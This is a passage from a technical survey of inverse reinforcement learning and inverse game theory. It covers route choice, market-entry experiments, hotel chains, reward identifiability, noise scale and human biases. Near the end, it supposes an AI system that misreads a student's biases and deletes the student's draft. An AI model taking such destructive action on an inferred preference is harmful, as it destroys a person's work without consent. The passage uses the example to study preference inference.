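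Uniform guessing scored about 6.8 in these games, and the true distribution scored about 2.7. MaxEnt ICE therefore achieved 81% to 94% of the possible improvement, compared with 64% to 84% for logistic regression. Its lead was largest for the new highway, where drivers had an option absent from the data. The petrol shortage is an odd test of transfer because it made drivers care more about fuel, whereas transfer assumes that tastes stay the same.

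The units of these scores are unclear. Waugh and colleagues define log loss in bits, so uniform guessing among 16,384 outcomes should score 14. The table is still useful for comparing the two methods, but not for working out how much probability each gave to the true outcomes.

### Students deciding whether to enter a market

The next test used data on real people from a competition that Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth organised in 2010 to predict behaviour in a market-entry game. In each round, four students decided at the same time whether to open a business. Those who entered received a random payoff averaging 10 − kE, where E was the number of entrants and k was a number the students didn't know. Those who stayed out received a random payoff averaging zero. After each round, the students saw their own payoff and what the other choice would have earned. Each game lasted 50 rounds, and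 the students earned money in proportion to their payoffs. The experiment produced 30,000 observations.

Waugh and colleagues used only the last 25 rounds of each game, when behaviour should have settled. They compared MaxEnt ICE with smoothed counting and with a logistic regression that in effect treated the four players as one chooser maximising their total utility. With expected payoff as the only feature, MaxEnt ICE had the lowest log loss at every sample size. Smoothed counting did only slightly better than uniform guessing, which has a log loss of 4 bits for the 16 possible outcomes.

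The researchers then added features that summarised earlier rounds, such as how often the players had entered, their average payoff and its variance, including versions that gave more weight to recent rounds. These features substantially improved both feature-based methods and narrowed the gap between them. Logistic regression was now better with little data, but MaxEnt ICE overtook it as the data grew. Waugh and colleagues conclude that the history features capture much of the strategic behaviour. For example, a student who has just seen three others enter and lose money can decide to stay out without predicting what they will do next. In repeated games, a model of how people react to recent results may therefore capture much of what a model of equilibrium does.

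### Hotel chains in Texas

The last test used data on six mid-scale hotel chains, including Holiday Inn and Ramada, in forty Texas counties. The economist Junichi Suzuki had collected the data to study how land-use regulation affects competition. Tax records over fifteen years gave 2,205 observations. In each quarter, each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, so there were 3⁶ = 729 possible joint outcomes. In over 80% of the observations, no chain acted. One chain acted in about 17%, and several acted in fewer than 3%.

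The features described each county's population, income, transport links and regulations. Waugh and colleagues divided them among the chains in proportion to the number of hotels each owned. They used both regret matching and utility matching, and gave all the chains the same weights for each switch. This reduces the number of parameters, but it implies that the chains differ only in their holdings, which the researchers acknowledge is incorrect.

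They measured each method's improvement in log loss over smoothed counting, using data held out of training:

| Method | All quarters | Quarters when at least one chain acted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Single-chooser maximum entropy | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| MaxEnt ICE | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Counting had a log loss of 1.58 bits over all quarters, so a 6.3% improvement means the model typically gave the actual outcome about 7% more probability. The gain is small because most quarters are uneventful and counting already predicts them well. In quarters when at least one chain acted, counting's log loss was 6.59 bits, and the same percentage improvement means about a third more probability.

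The three methods were equally good, within the margin of error, at predicting whether any chain would act. MaxEnt ICE's advantage came entirely from predicting which chain would act and what it would do. This fits the idea behind the method, since a growing county attracts investment from some chain, but which one builds there depends on what its rivals are doing. Single-chooser maximum entropy, which doesn't model rivals' responses, achieved about two thirds of the gain.

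Waugh and colleagues also used the models to study regulation. Adding the regulatory features made logistic regression slightly better at predicting whether any chain would act, by 0.0044 bits (standard error 0.0019). They see this as agreeing with Suzuki's conclusion that regulation affects decisions to build. The regulatory features had little or no bearing on which chain acted, which they take as a sign that the rules did not favour particular chains. Predictive value is weak evidence for either conclusion, because counties with strict rules differ from others in many ways and the experiment did not test how chains respond when the rules change.

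### Games with many steps

The hotel study treated every quarter as a separate game, although a new hotel affects everyone's choices for years. Waugh and colleagues left sequences of linked games for future work. The usual framework for them is the Markov game, a Markov decision process in which several players act at every step and each has its own reward. Such a game has far too many joint strategies to list.

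Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the regret constraints with a model of noisy responses. The players take turns revising their actions, each choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward) while the others' actions stay fixed. A higher λ makes players choose higher-reward actions more consistently. If they keep revising, the frequencies of the joint actions converge to a stable distribution, which Yu and colleagues call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a Markov game, the reward includes the value of later steps, with an entropy bonus as in the causal model.

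This distribution generally has no formula, so Yu and colleagues instead fit a pseudolikelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of each player's action given the other players' actions. As the data grow, it leads to the same weights as the full likelihood.

In the original two-driver game, where the highway takes 10 or 20 minutes, this method recovers a time penalty that a path model fitted to driver 1's trips alone can miss entirely. Suppose the drivers take different roads on 90% of mornings. Whatever driver 2 does, one road is 5 minutes quicker for driver 1, who takes it nine times out of ten. The odds of 9 to 1 must equal exp(5θ), so the penalty θ is 0.44 per minute.

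For large games, Yu and colleagues estimate the partition function from samples. They do this with adversarial training, as Zhao and Liang later did for taxi routes, but they train a separate pair of networks for each player, which gives each player a separate reward estimate. Unlike MaxEnt ICE, the method does not need a list of joint outcomes or a formula for how the environment responds, but it needs a simulator in which to try out actions.

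The experiments used simulated agents in small two-dimensional worlds. In one task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. The demonstrators, the agents whose behaviour the methods learned from, had an average return of −43.2, and agents acting at random had −391.3. The new method reached −47.5, compared with −52.8 for an earlier adversarial method that imitates behaviour without recovering a separate reward function. The inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.56 for the earlier method's training signal. In a competitive task, where one agent tried to keep another away from a target, the average correlations were lower, at 0.69 for the new method and 0.45 for the earlier one. All the demonstrators were trained programs pursuing known rewards, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would infer what people want.

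Yu and colleagues argue that methods based on exact equilibria may not work well when players make mistakes. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues found that the better model depends on whether the players coordinate. They simulated two cars approaching a junction without signals and compared a correlated-equilibrium model with a noisy-response model, in which both drivers react to the last joint action. When the data came from a correlated equilibrium, the equilibrium model's estimated weights had an average error of 0.017, compared with 0.043 for the noisy-response model. When the drivers acted independently, the equilibrium model no longer fitted well, while the noisy-response model predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. An analyst with real traffic data would have to find out whether the drivers coordinate.

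### Research in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work aims to reproduce good play rather than explain it. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, studied how much data an imitator needs so that opponents can't exploit it. They started from a problem that Tang and colleagues had identified, which is that some deviations lead to situations absent from the records. Features can help the imitator recognize that a new situation resembles a familiar one, but they must also preserve the differences that matter. Features that describe every situation identically make the records look complete but don't help the imitator choose an action.

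An imitator that can ask an expert what to do in any situation avoids the problem. Viano and colleagues proved that the number of questions it needs depends on the number of features, not on how well the records cover the game. A neural-network version clearly outperformed simple copying at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4. Researchers who have only historical records of drivers or hotel chains can't ask such questions.

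Other researchers aim to recover the rewards themselves. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast this aim with that of Waugh and colleagues, whose primary goal they describe as predicting behaviour. They study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and assume a quantal response equilibrium, where each player chooses better actions more often and expects the same of the opponent. Their method first estimates how often each player uses each action, then solves linear equations for the payoff weights. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward for each participant from recorded social behaviour, without further interaction. It judges a reward by whether that reward makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each participant expected the others to do.

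*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) assumes only that players learn from experience well enough for their average regret to shrink over time, not that their play is in equilibrium. An outside analyst pays the players according to what they do, sends them signals, and infers their utilities from how they respond. These interventions provide evidence that passive records lack, but few analysts can pay the people they study.

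*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) uses regret to fit utilities. It chooses the utilities that minimize a loss equal to the total the players could have gained by each changing only their own action. Waugh and colleagues instead limited the regret of a prediction under all possible utilities. The new loss is convex and can be computed by finding each player's best response separately, which avoids the sum over joint outcomes. In simulations of firms competing over quantities, the method stayed accurate when the observations were noisy or inconsistent with any single equilibrium, while an older approach based on exact equilibrium conditions gave degenerate estimates.

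## Which costs and payoffs observed choices can pin down

A model can predict people's choices accurately even if its costs differ from the ones that influenced those choices. An economist who wants to know what drivers value therefore needs more than accurate predictions. A cost function is identified if unlimited data of the kind being collected would rule out every alternative. If several cost functions would still fit, collecting more records of the same kind reduces sampling error but can't determine which one is correct.

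Even if people choose exactly as the soft Bellman recursion describes, and the analyst knows every transition and choice probability, the choices don't determine how the cost of a route divides among its stages or how large the costs are compared with the noise.

### Moving costs from one road to another

In the network with two roads from the bridge to the office, suppose that a left turn from home leads to the bridge and a right turn to the ring road. At a penalty of ln 2 per minute, 86% of drivers turn left. Adding 2 minutes to the left turn and taking 2 minutes off both roads from the bridge leaves every route's total unchanged, so the model predicts exactly the same choices.

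In general, an analyst can give each place i any number h(i), called a potential, and replace the cost c(i, j) of each road by c(i, j) + h(j) − h(i). Along a route, the potentials of the places in between cancel:

new cost(path) = cost(path) + h(destination) − h(origin).

The cost of every route between the same two points therefore changes by the same amount, so the path probabilities, which depend only on differences in cost, stay the same. Observing trips between other points doesn't help identify the costs, because the change cancels for every pair of points.

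Altitude is an example of a potential on real roads. All routes between two places have the same net climb, so if a model has one weight for metres climbed and another for metres descended, observed routes can determine only the sum of the two weights.

When outcomes are uncertain and later rewards count for less, the same change in terms of rewards is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′),

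where Φ is the potential. Kang gives a short proof that it leaves behaviour alone. Suppose the value of every action in each state s rises by Φ(s). A soft maximum of numbers that all rise by the same amount rises by that amount too, so the future contributes an extra γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′), which the last term of the formula takes away again. That leaves an increase of Φ(s) for every action in s, and the choice probabilities don't change.

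In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) used potentials to study reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward function. Programmers who do this want the optimal policy to stay the same, but a bonus for arriving at the bridge, with no matching penalty for leaving it, might make driving in circles worthwhile. Ng and his coauthors proved that adding a difference of potentials never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

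For inference, the important question is whether anything besides a potential can hide from the data. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, answered it for the economists' model, and Cao and colleagues answered it for the causal entropy model. If two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities in the same environment, they differ by a potential. Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the reward functions that fit a policy π:

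r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the noise scale. The analyst can pick any list of values v, one for each state, and the formula supplies the one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy. Counting shows why so much freedom remains. A network of 100 junctions with three exits each has 300 rewards. The three probabilities at each junction add to one, so the data supply only 200 independent numbers, which leaves 100 free, one for each junction.

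This still leaves the analyst far less freedom than if people chose perfectly. A perfect choice shows only that one action is worth at least as much as another, while the odds of a noisy choice show how much their values differ. An analyst who has a model of the inconsistency that made the early inverse methods fail can therefore learn from it.

### Which forecasts survive

Setting v to zero in the formula gives an extreme case that Rawat and Rust discuss, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. A person with these rewards doesn't need to look ahead, because every state has the same value. The table compares this cost function with the true one and with the one that moves 2 minutes to the left turn. Costs are in minutes, and the last three columns give the predicted share of drivers who turn left.

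| Costs | Left turn to bridge | Bridge to office, old / new road | Right turn to ring road | Ring road to office | Now | After a closure | After a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | 6 / 7 | 3 | 9 | 86% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 minutes moved | 6 | 4 / 5 | 3 | 9 | 86% | 67% | 11% |
| Log probabilities | 0.22 | 0.58 / 1.58 | 2.81 | 0 | 86% | 67% | 86% |

When the city closes the old road from the bridge, all three cost functions give the right forecast, because the closure removes a route without changing the cost differences between the remaining routes. Even the last row gives a better forecast here than copying past behaviour. All three are also right about a known delay on one road, because the delay adds the same amount to a route's cost under each of them.

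In the diversion, the left turn still takes 4 minutes but now leads to the ring road. The true total costs are 13 minutes for drivers who turn left and 12 for those who turn right, so a third of drivers turn left. The second cost function adds 2 minutes to the left turn and subtracts them from the roads after the bridge. Drivers no longer reach those roads, so this function predicts too few left turns. The third cost function predicts no change.

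The forecast fails because the analyst attached the extra 2 minutes to the turn. If the analyst had attached them to arriving at the bridge, the forecast would have dropped them once drivers no longer arrived there, and it would have been right. As long as every left turn leads to the bridge, drivers' choices are the same whether the 2 minutes belong to the turn or to the arrival.

Rawat and Rust make the same point in general terms, but they also cite 2021 work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some important classes of forecast are the same under every function that fits the data. An analyst can therefore test a forecast before relying on it by adding an arbitrary potential to the fitted costs and checking whether the forecast changes.

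### How much people care and how noisily they choose

Choice probabilities depend on rewards divided by the noise scale. If the rewards and the noise scale both double, so do all the values in the soft Bellman recursion, and the probabilities stay the same. For routes of 10 and 12 minutes, a penalty of 0.69 per minute with a noise scale of 1 and a penalty of 6.9 per minute with a noise scale of 10 both produce an 80/20 split. Because observed choices can't distinguish these cases, the path model fixes the noise scale at 1.

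The noise scale doesn't affect the ratio of one weight to another. If drivers dislike a turn as much as 40 seconds of travel at one scale, they do at any other. The analyst can also express the noise scale in minutes. It is 1/0.69, or about 1.4 minutes, for the 80/20 drivers, and about 4.9 minutes for drivers in another city who split 60/40 on identical routes. But the analyst can't tell from this comparison whether the drivers in the second city mind delay less or whether unseen factors influence their choices more.

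Forecasts go wrong if the noise scale changes and the analyst doesn't know it. An app that halves the noise would raise the odds in favour of the faster route from 4:1 to 16:1, and its share from 80% to 94%. The same change would occur if drivers came to dislike delay twice as much. Observing the drivers on a second network doesn't separate the two explanations, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves behaviour unchanged on every network.

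### Settling the potential by assumption

The usual remedy in economics is to treat the reward of one action in each state as known. In Rust's study of bus engines, this anchor action is replacing the engine. Kang sets out the proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar, that one anchor per state is enough. If a* is the anchor in state s, the soft recursion implies

V(s) = r(s, a*) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) − ln π(a* | s).

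V is the only unknown in these equations, and with discounting they have exactly one solution. The value of any other action is then V(s) + ln π(a | s), and its reward is that value minus the discounted average value of the next state.

On the road network, suppose the analyst knows that the right turn costs 3 minutes, the ring road 9 and the old road from the bridge 6. Two thirds of drivers at the bridge take the old road, so the soft cost from the bridge to the office is 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 minutes. One driver in seven turns right at home, onto a route that costs 3 + 9 = 12 minutes, so the soft cost from home is 12 − 2.8 = 9.2. The other six in seven turn left, so the total cost of going left is 9.2 + 0.2 = 9.4. Subtracting the 5.4 from the bridge onwards leaves 4 minutes for the left turn itself, which is its true cost.

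Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Each description is accurate for some uses of the model. If the analyst wrongly puts the old road at 4 minutes, the same calculation gives 6 for the left turn, as in the second row of the table. That error doesn't affect a forecast about a closure, but it makes a forecast about a diversion wrong.

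Some settings give a believable reason to fix the reward for one option. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. A reader who stops for good gets nothing more from the story, so the reward for stopping is zero. Fixing this value let Lee and colleagues separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from the hope of better ones, and then simulate other pricing schemes. In the simulations, charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free raised revenue.

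Restricting the form of the reward is another way to determine the potential. A model with a few feature weights usually can't reproduce a potential (altitude is an exception), but a model with a free adjustment for every road segment can reproduce any potential. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the reward depends only on the state. All the actions in a state must then have the same reward, whereas a potential changes their rewards by different amounts unless they lead to places with the same potential. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu and colleagues, 2018) relies on this assumption to obtain a reward that works in new environments. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. A policy that imitated earlier movements failed completely, but with the learned reward the ant developed a crawling gait.

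Kang lists four conditions for the method to recover the true reward. The reward must depend only on the state, each action in a given state must always have the same result, the states must be sufficiently connected, and training must reach the exact optimum. If any condition fails, the ambiguity returns. The first condition rules out most economic applications, since a fare or a toll is a cost of an action.

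A deadline can also help identify rewards. Just before it, people weigh only the immediate reward and whatever they receive at the end. Earlier, they also weigh the value of the states each action leads to. If the rewards stay the same over time and the analyst knows the final payment, the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches shows how much of an action's appeal comes from the future. Cao and colleagues prove that this works only if people can reach every state in some common number of steps and their actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. The method can fail when every move takes people between two groups of states, as a knight in chess moves between light and dark squares, because an addition to the rewards in one group can cancel a subtraction in the other.

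### Observing the same preferences in different environments

An analyst who sees the diversion happen can rule out cost functions that the original records could not. Under a cost function with potentials h, the left turn after the diversion has a cost 1 + h(bridge) − h(ring road) minutes higher than the right turn. If a third of drivers then turn left, the difference must be 1 minute, so the two potentials are equal. This rules out the second and third rows of the table.

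The analyst could still take 2 minutes off both roads out of the bridge and the ring road and add 2 minutes to both turns at home without changing any choice, before or after the diversion. If the left turn led straight to the office for a day, that day's choices would rule this out too. The only unknown left would be a fixed amount added to every trip from home, which affects no decision.

Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Take two environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities, p and p̃, or different discount factors, γ and γ̃. The choices in both identify the rewards up to a constant if the equation

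w(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

has no solution except those in which w or w̃ is constant. Each side is the change that a potential makes to the rewards. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition, identification fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second can lead to the same altered rewards. The equation must hold for every action in every state, while each state adds only two unknowns, so two environments usually suffice if they differ in enough ways. The diversion changed a single turn, which was not enough.

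The two records may come from different people if those people have the same rewards, a case developed in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An analyst might compare patient and impatient people with the same rewards, since different discount factors can also separate immediate from future rewards. In both papers, the analyst already knows the noise scale.

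Environments that differ only slightly may meet the condition and still be of little use. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can then cause large errors in the rewards. In the road example, the forecasts for the diversion ranged from 11% to 86%, so even a rough count of left turns would be enough to distinguish the cost functions. If a change moved the forecasts by only one percentage point, distinguishing them would take thousands of observations.

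An analyst who can choose the environments should therefore look for those in which the remaining cost functions predict different behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gives a method for this. It suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction or mass is easy but a skilled operator's time is expensive. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a usable estimate of the reward weights. It then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the weights. For the next demonstration, it selects the environment where behaviour depends most on combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

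Villin and colleagues judge the estimated weights by how much reward an expert would lose by following a policy planned with them in the worst of the available environments. They prove that after n rounds this loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows the noise scale. In an environment unlike the available ones, some error may remain after any number of demonstrations, because the expert's choices never depended on the weights that matter there.

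### Reporting every cost function that fits

If the analyst has no credible assumption and no second environment, they can report every cost function that fits the observed choices, a set known as the feasible reward set. For the road network, this set gives a forecast of 67% for the closure but a wide range for the diversion, including 11%, 33% and 86%.

An analyst can find the set of feasible reward functions without a model of noise if they can bound how far people fall short of the best they could do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume such a bound for each person they observe. They keep the reward functions under which every person's loss is within that person's bound. These conditions are all linear, so a linear programme can search the set.

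In the original two-route example, drivers average 0.4 minutes more than the faster route takes. If they lose at most 1 unit of reward on average, the penalty per minute can be no higher than 2.5. It could also be slightly negative, which would mean that drivers enjoy travel time and prefer the 12-minute route. Their average is 1.6 minutes short of that route's time, so the penalty is at least −0.63. If the same drivers average 2 minutes above the minimum on another trip, with the same limit on lost reward, the upper bound falls to 0.5.

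Data from each new person can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the behaviour of imperfect people can be enough to recover the rewards that make a perfect policy optimal, provided that it covers enough of the possible situations. They also construct cases in which the feasible set approaches the right answer while a maximum-entropy estimate keeps a fixed error. Their result depends on the limits, since a limit that is too strict excludes the true reward and one that is too loose leaves the set too large to be useful. A constant reward always satisfies the limits, so anyone who needs a single reward function must add a rule for choosing one from the set.

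### Payoffs from noisy play

In games, the same difficulties arise for each player, and the presence of other players adds a new one. Waugh and colleagues avoided these difficulties by limiting regret under every weighting of the features, without choosing a payoff function. Their method can predict which hotel chain will build in a county, but it doesn't show how much a chain would pay to keep a rival out. Liao and colleagues want to answer the second kind of question, so they need a specific model of how players choose.

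Their model is the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player chooses actions with logit probabilities, based on how well each action does on average against the other player's actual behaviour. Both sets of probabilities must be consistent with each other. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, with Q(a, b) as the payoff to the first player, the conditions are

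μ(a) ∝ exp(Σ Q(a, b) ν(b) / λ), summing over b, and ν(b) ∝ exp(−Σ Q(a, b) μ(a) / λ), summing over a,

where μ and ν are the two players' probabilities and λ is the noise scale. Such a game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium.

A penalty kick shows how much these conditions can determine. The kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right at the same moment, with both directions as the kicker sees them. If the keeper guesses correctly, the kicker gets 0. Otherwise, a shot to the left is worth x and a shot to the right is worth y. Let p be the probability that the kicker shoots left and q the probability that the keeper dives left. With a noise scale of 1, taking logarithms of the odds gives

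ln[p / (1 − p)] = (1 − q)x − qy

ln[q / (1 − q)] = px − (1 − p)y.

If the kicker shoots left half the time and the keeper dives left 60% of the time, the solution is x = 2.43 and y = 1.62, so the kicker's left-hand shot is worth 1.5 times as much as the right-hand one.

There are only two equations because each player's two probabilities add to one. If the first player has m actions and the second has n, the same steps give (m − 1) + (n − 1) = m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs. When each player has ten actions, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, and prove that the weights are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. Under this rank condition, a two-by-two game can determine at most two weights.

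If the penalty kick has a third unknown weight, the observed play no longer determines the weights. Suppose the keeper sometimes fails to stop a left-hand shot despite guessing correctly, so that such a shot is worth z on average. Then x = 2.43 + 6z and y = 1.62 + 5z fit the same play for any z. The ratio of x to y falls from 1.5 towards 1.2 as z grows from zero, so without knowing z, the analyst can't even tell how much better the left-hand shot is.

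Two equations don't always determine two unknowns either. If both players choose left half the time, both equations reduce to x = y, and the size of the payoffs is unknown. So whether the rank condition holds depends on how people play as well as on the rules of the game. When it fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the set of weights that fit.

They also assume that the analyst knows the noise scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops this assumption. Choices alone can't distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless player with a lot at stake, so the paper requires the squares of the payoff weights to add up to 1. The payoffs and noise scale are then both unique if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. The method first solves the equations as if the noise scale were 1, which gives the weights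 divided by the true noise scale. It then rescales these so that their squares add up to 1, and the rescaling factor is the noise scale.

For the penalty kick, the first step gives 2.43 and 1.62, a vector of length 2.92. Rescaling it to an assumed length of 1 gives payoffs of 0.83 and 0.55 and a noise scale of 0.34. If the true length is 10, all three numbers should be ten times as large, but the ratio of the payoffs is still 1.5. Virk and colleagues tested assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true one in simulated games, and the ratios between weights stayed accurate. The noise scale was wrong by the same factor as the assumed length. An analyst can therefore use it to judge how carefully the players choose only if the size of the stakes is known, for example because the players compete for a fixed sum of money.

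### How much data a set of payoffs requires

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, make no assumption about features or noise. They suppose that two players are in a Nash equilibrium and ask how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the set of all payoffs consistent with it. (They describe Waugh and colleagues as having recovered a polytope of payoff functions, but the ICE polytope is a set of predictions about play.)

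If the equilibrium is exact, no fixed number of observations is always enough to determine which payoffs are possible. Suppose one player always does the same thing and the other always picks action B over action A. Then B's payoff must be at least as high as A's. If the second player instead picks A once in a million rounds, the two payoffs must be equal, because a player in an exact equilibrium never uses an inferior action. The set of possible payoffs shrinks abruptly from a region to a line, but a sample of any realistic size would look the same in both cases. Burton and Toint's method for road costs had the same weakness.

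One of the two solutions Barbara and colleagues offer is to assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability. The analyst then needs enough observations to see every action that players use. If the minimum is 1%, it takes 299 rounds to be 95% sure of seeing a particular one of these actions at least once. Beyond that, the number of observations needed grows with the number of actions and with the inverse square of the permitted error.

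The other way is to let players fall short of their best response by up to α. The set then no longer jumps, but the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/α, so an analyst who assumes nearly perfect play needs far more data than one who allows for moderate mistakes. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. They see the set as a starting point from which an analyst can select one payoff function by whatever rule suits the application.

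### Rivals who behave differently

When a game lasts many periods, a firm's choices reflect its current profit and the value of its future position, averaged over what its rivals might do. Suppose a new hotel earns 10 if a rival stays out of the county and 2 if the rival builds, and the rival builds half the time. The hotel earns 6 on average, so its owner behaves the same as an owner who earns 6 whatever the rival does. In a county where the rival builds three quarters of the time, the first owner earns 4 on average and the second still earns 6, so they behave differently.

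In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (September 2026), Liu and Lin proved that changes in how actions affect future conditions help to remove the potential, as they do for a single chooser, but can't show how profit depends on rivals. Showing that requires variation in rivals' behaviour, which can't remove the potential if profit may depend on a rival's action in any way at all.

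They also counted how much variation is necessary. Let M be the number of states and K the number of separate features that describe the effect of rivals' actions. The analyst needs to observe at least

(MK − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up,

different patterns of rival behaviour. In the smallest case, there are two states, two actions for the firm and two for a single rival, which makes eight unknown payoffs. Identifying them up to a constant takes three patterns of rival behaviour and two sets of transition probabilities. With ten states and three rivals that can each be in or out of the market, an unrestricted model needs nine patterns. If each rival's effect simply adds to the others', K falls from eight to four and five patterns are enough.

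These counts assume that payoffs are the same everywhere and only the circumstances differ. If hotels in two counties earn different profits for unrelated reasons, the counties are not two observations of one game.

Meeting the count may still leave the payoffs practically unknown. A rival that builds with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three counties supplies three patterns, but they are nearly identical. If rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, measuring the effect of a single rival equally precisely takes about a hundred times as much data. Measuring an effect that occurs only when two rivals are present together takes about ten thousand times as much, because it shows up only through the product of the changes in both rivals' behaviour. Adding more sets of transition probabilities doesn't help.

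Liu and Lin checked what this means for American Airlines and Southwest on 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 quarterly observations, so few observations show how American behaves without it. In their main specification, the data identified 42 of 48 possible combinations of payoffs. But for the best-measured combination that depended on Southwest's presence, the confidence interval was 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that span would take about 35 times as much information.

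## When people are not noisy optimisers

Many real mistakes have a consistent direction, but the path and causal models treat mistakes as noise without one. For example, a student who always underestimates how long a paper will take misses one deadline after another. If an analyst treats such a mistake as noise, the fitted model misrepresents it as a preference, and more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

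### Lunch at the wrong place

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. The paper explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. Unlike a constant discount factor, this rule can reverse a preference as the rewards come closer. It fits people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

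Suppose a meal at the cafe is worth 7 to Alice, a donut is worth 4, and k is 1. The donut shop is three steps from her home and the cafe is two steps further on.

| Where Alice is | Discounted value of the donut | Discounted value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 4/4 = 1.00 | 7/6 = 1.17 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 4/1 = 4.00 | 7/3 = 2.33 |

At home she values the cafe more than the donut, so she heads for the cafe without foreseeing that her preference will reverse. At the door she values the donut more, by 1.67. With a noise scale of 1, the odds that she goes in are exp(1.67), or about 5.3 to 1, so she eats a donut on 84% of these trips.

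An analyst who fits these choices with a noisy-optimiser model that has no discounting has to attribute the odds to taste alone. In the fitted model, a donut is worth 1.67 more to Alice than a meal at the cafe, when it is actually worth 3 less. If Alice orders lunch in advance and either meal takes three steps to arrive, the discounted values are 7/4 for the cafe and 4/4 for donuts. She then chooses the cafe 68% of the time, but the model still predicts donuts 84% of the time.

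Evans and colleagues consider many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and use Bayes' rule to find which best explain the behaviour. These include people who foresee their own temptation and people who don't. In one test, a person eats donuts at two lunches out of three and at the other takes a long detour around the donut shop to reach the cafe. Their method gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the cafe. With a model that leaves out time inconsistency, they infer a preference for donuts and have to treat the detour as noise.

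The researchers also showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is hard to tell from an even split. But it suggests that people don't simply assume a person's most frequent choice is their favourite.

When other participants explained a single walk without any background information, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary tastes more often than temptation. Perhaps the walker didn't know that a nearer donut shop was open, or was heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. Each explanation implies different preferences, so allowing for more kinds of mistake makes the inference less certain.

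Assuming the wrong kind of mistake can be as bad as ignoring mistakes altogether. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early but misjudges the time required, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An analyst who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an AI system with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

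But a bias can be informative if the analyst knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are worth, and so reveals nothing about their value, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### One policy, many explanations

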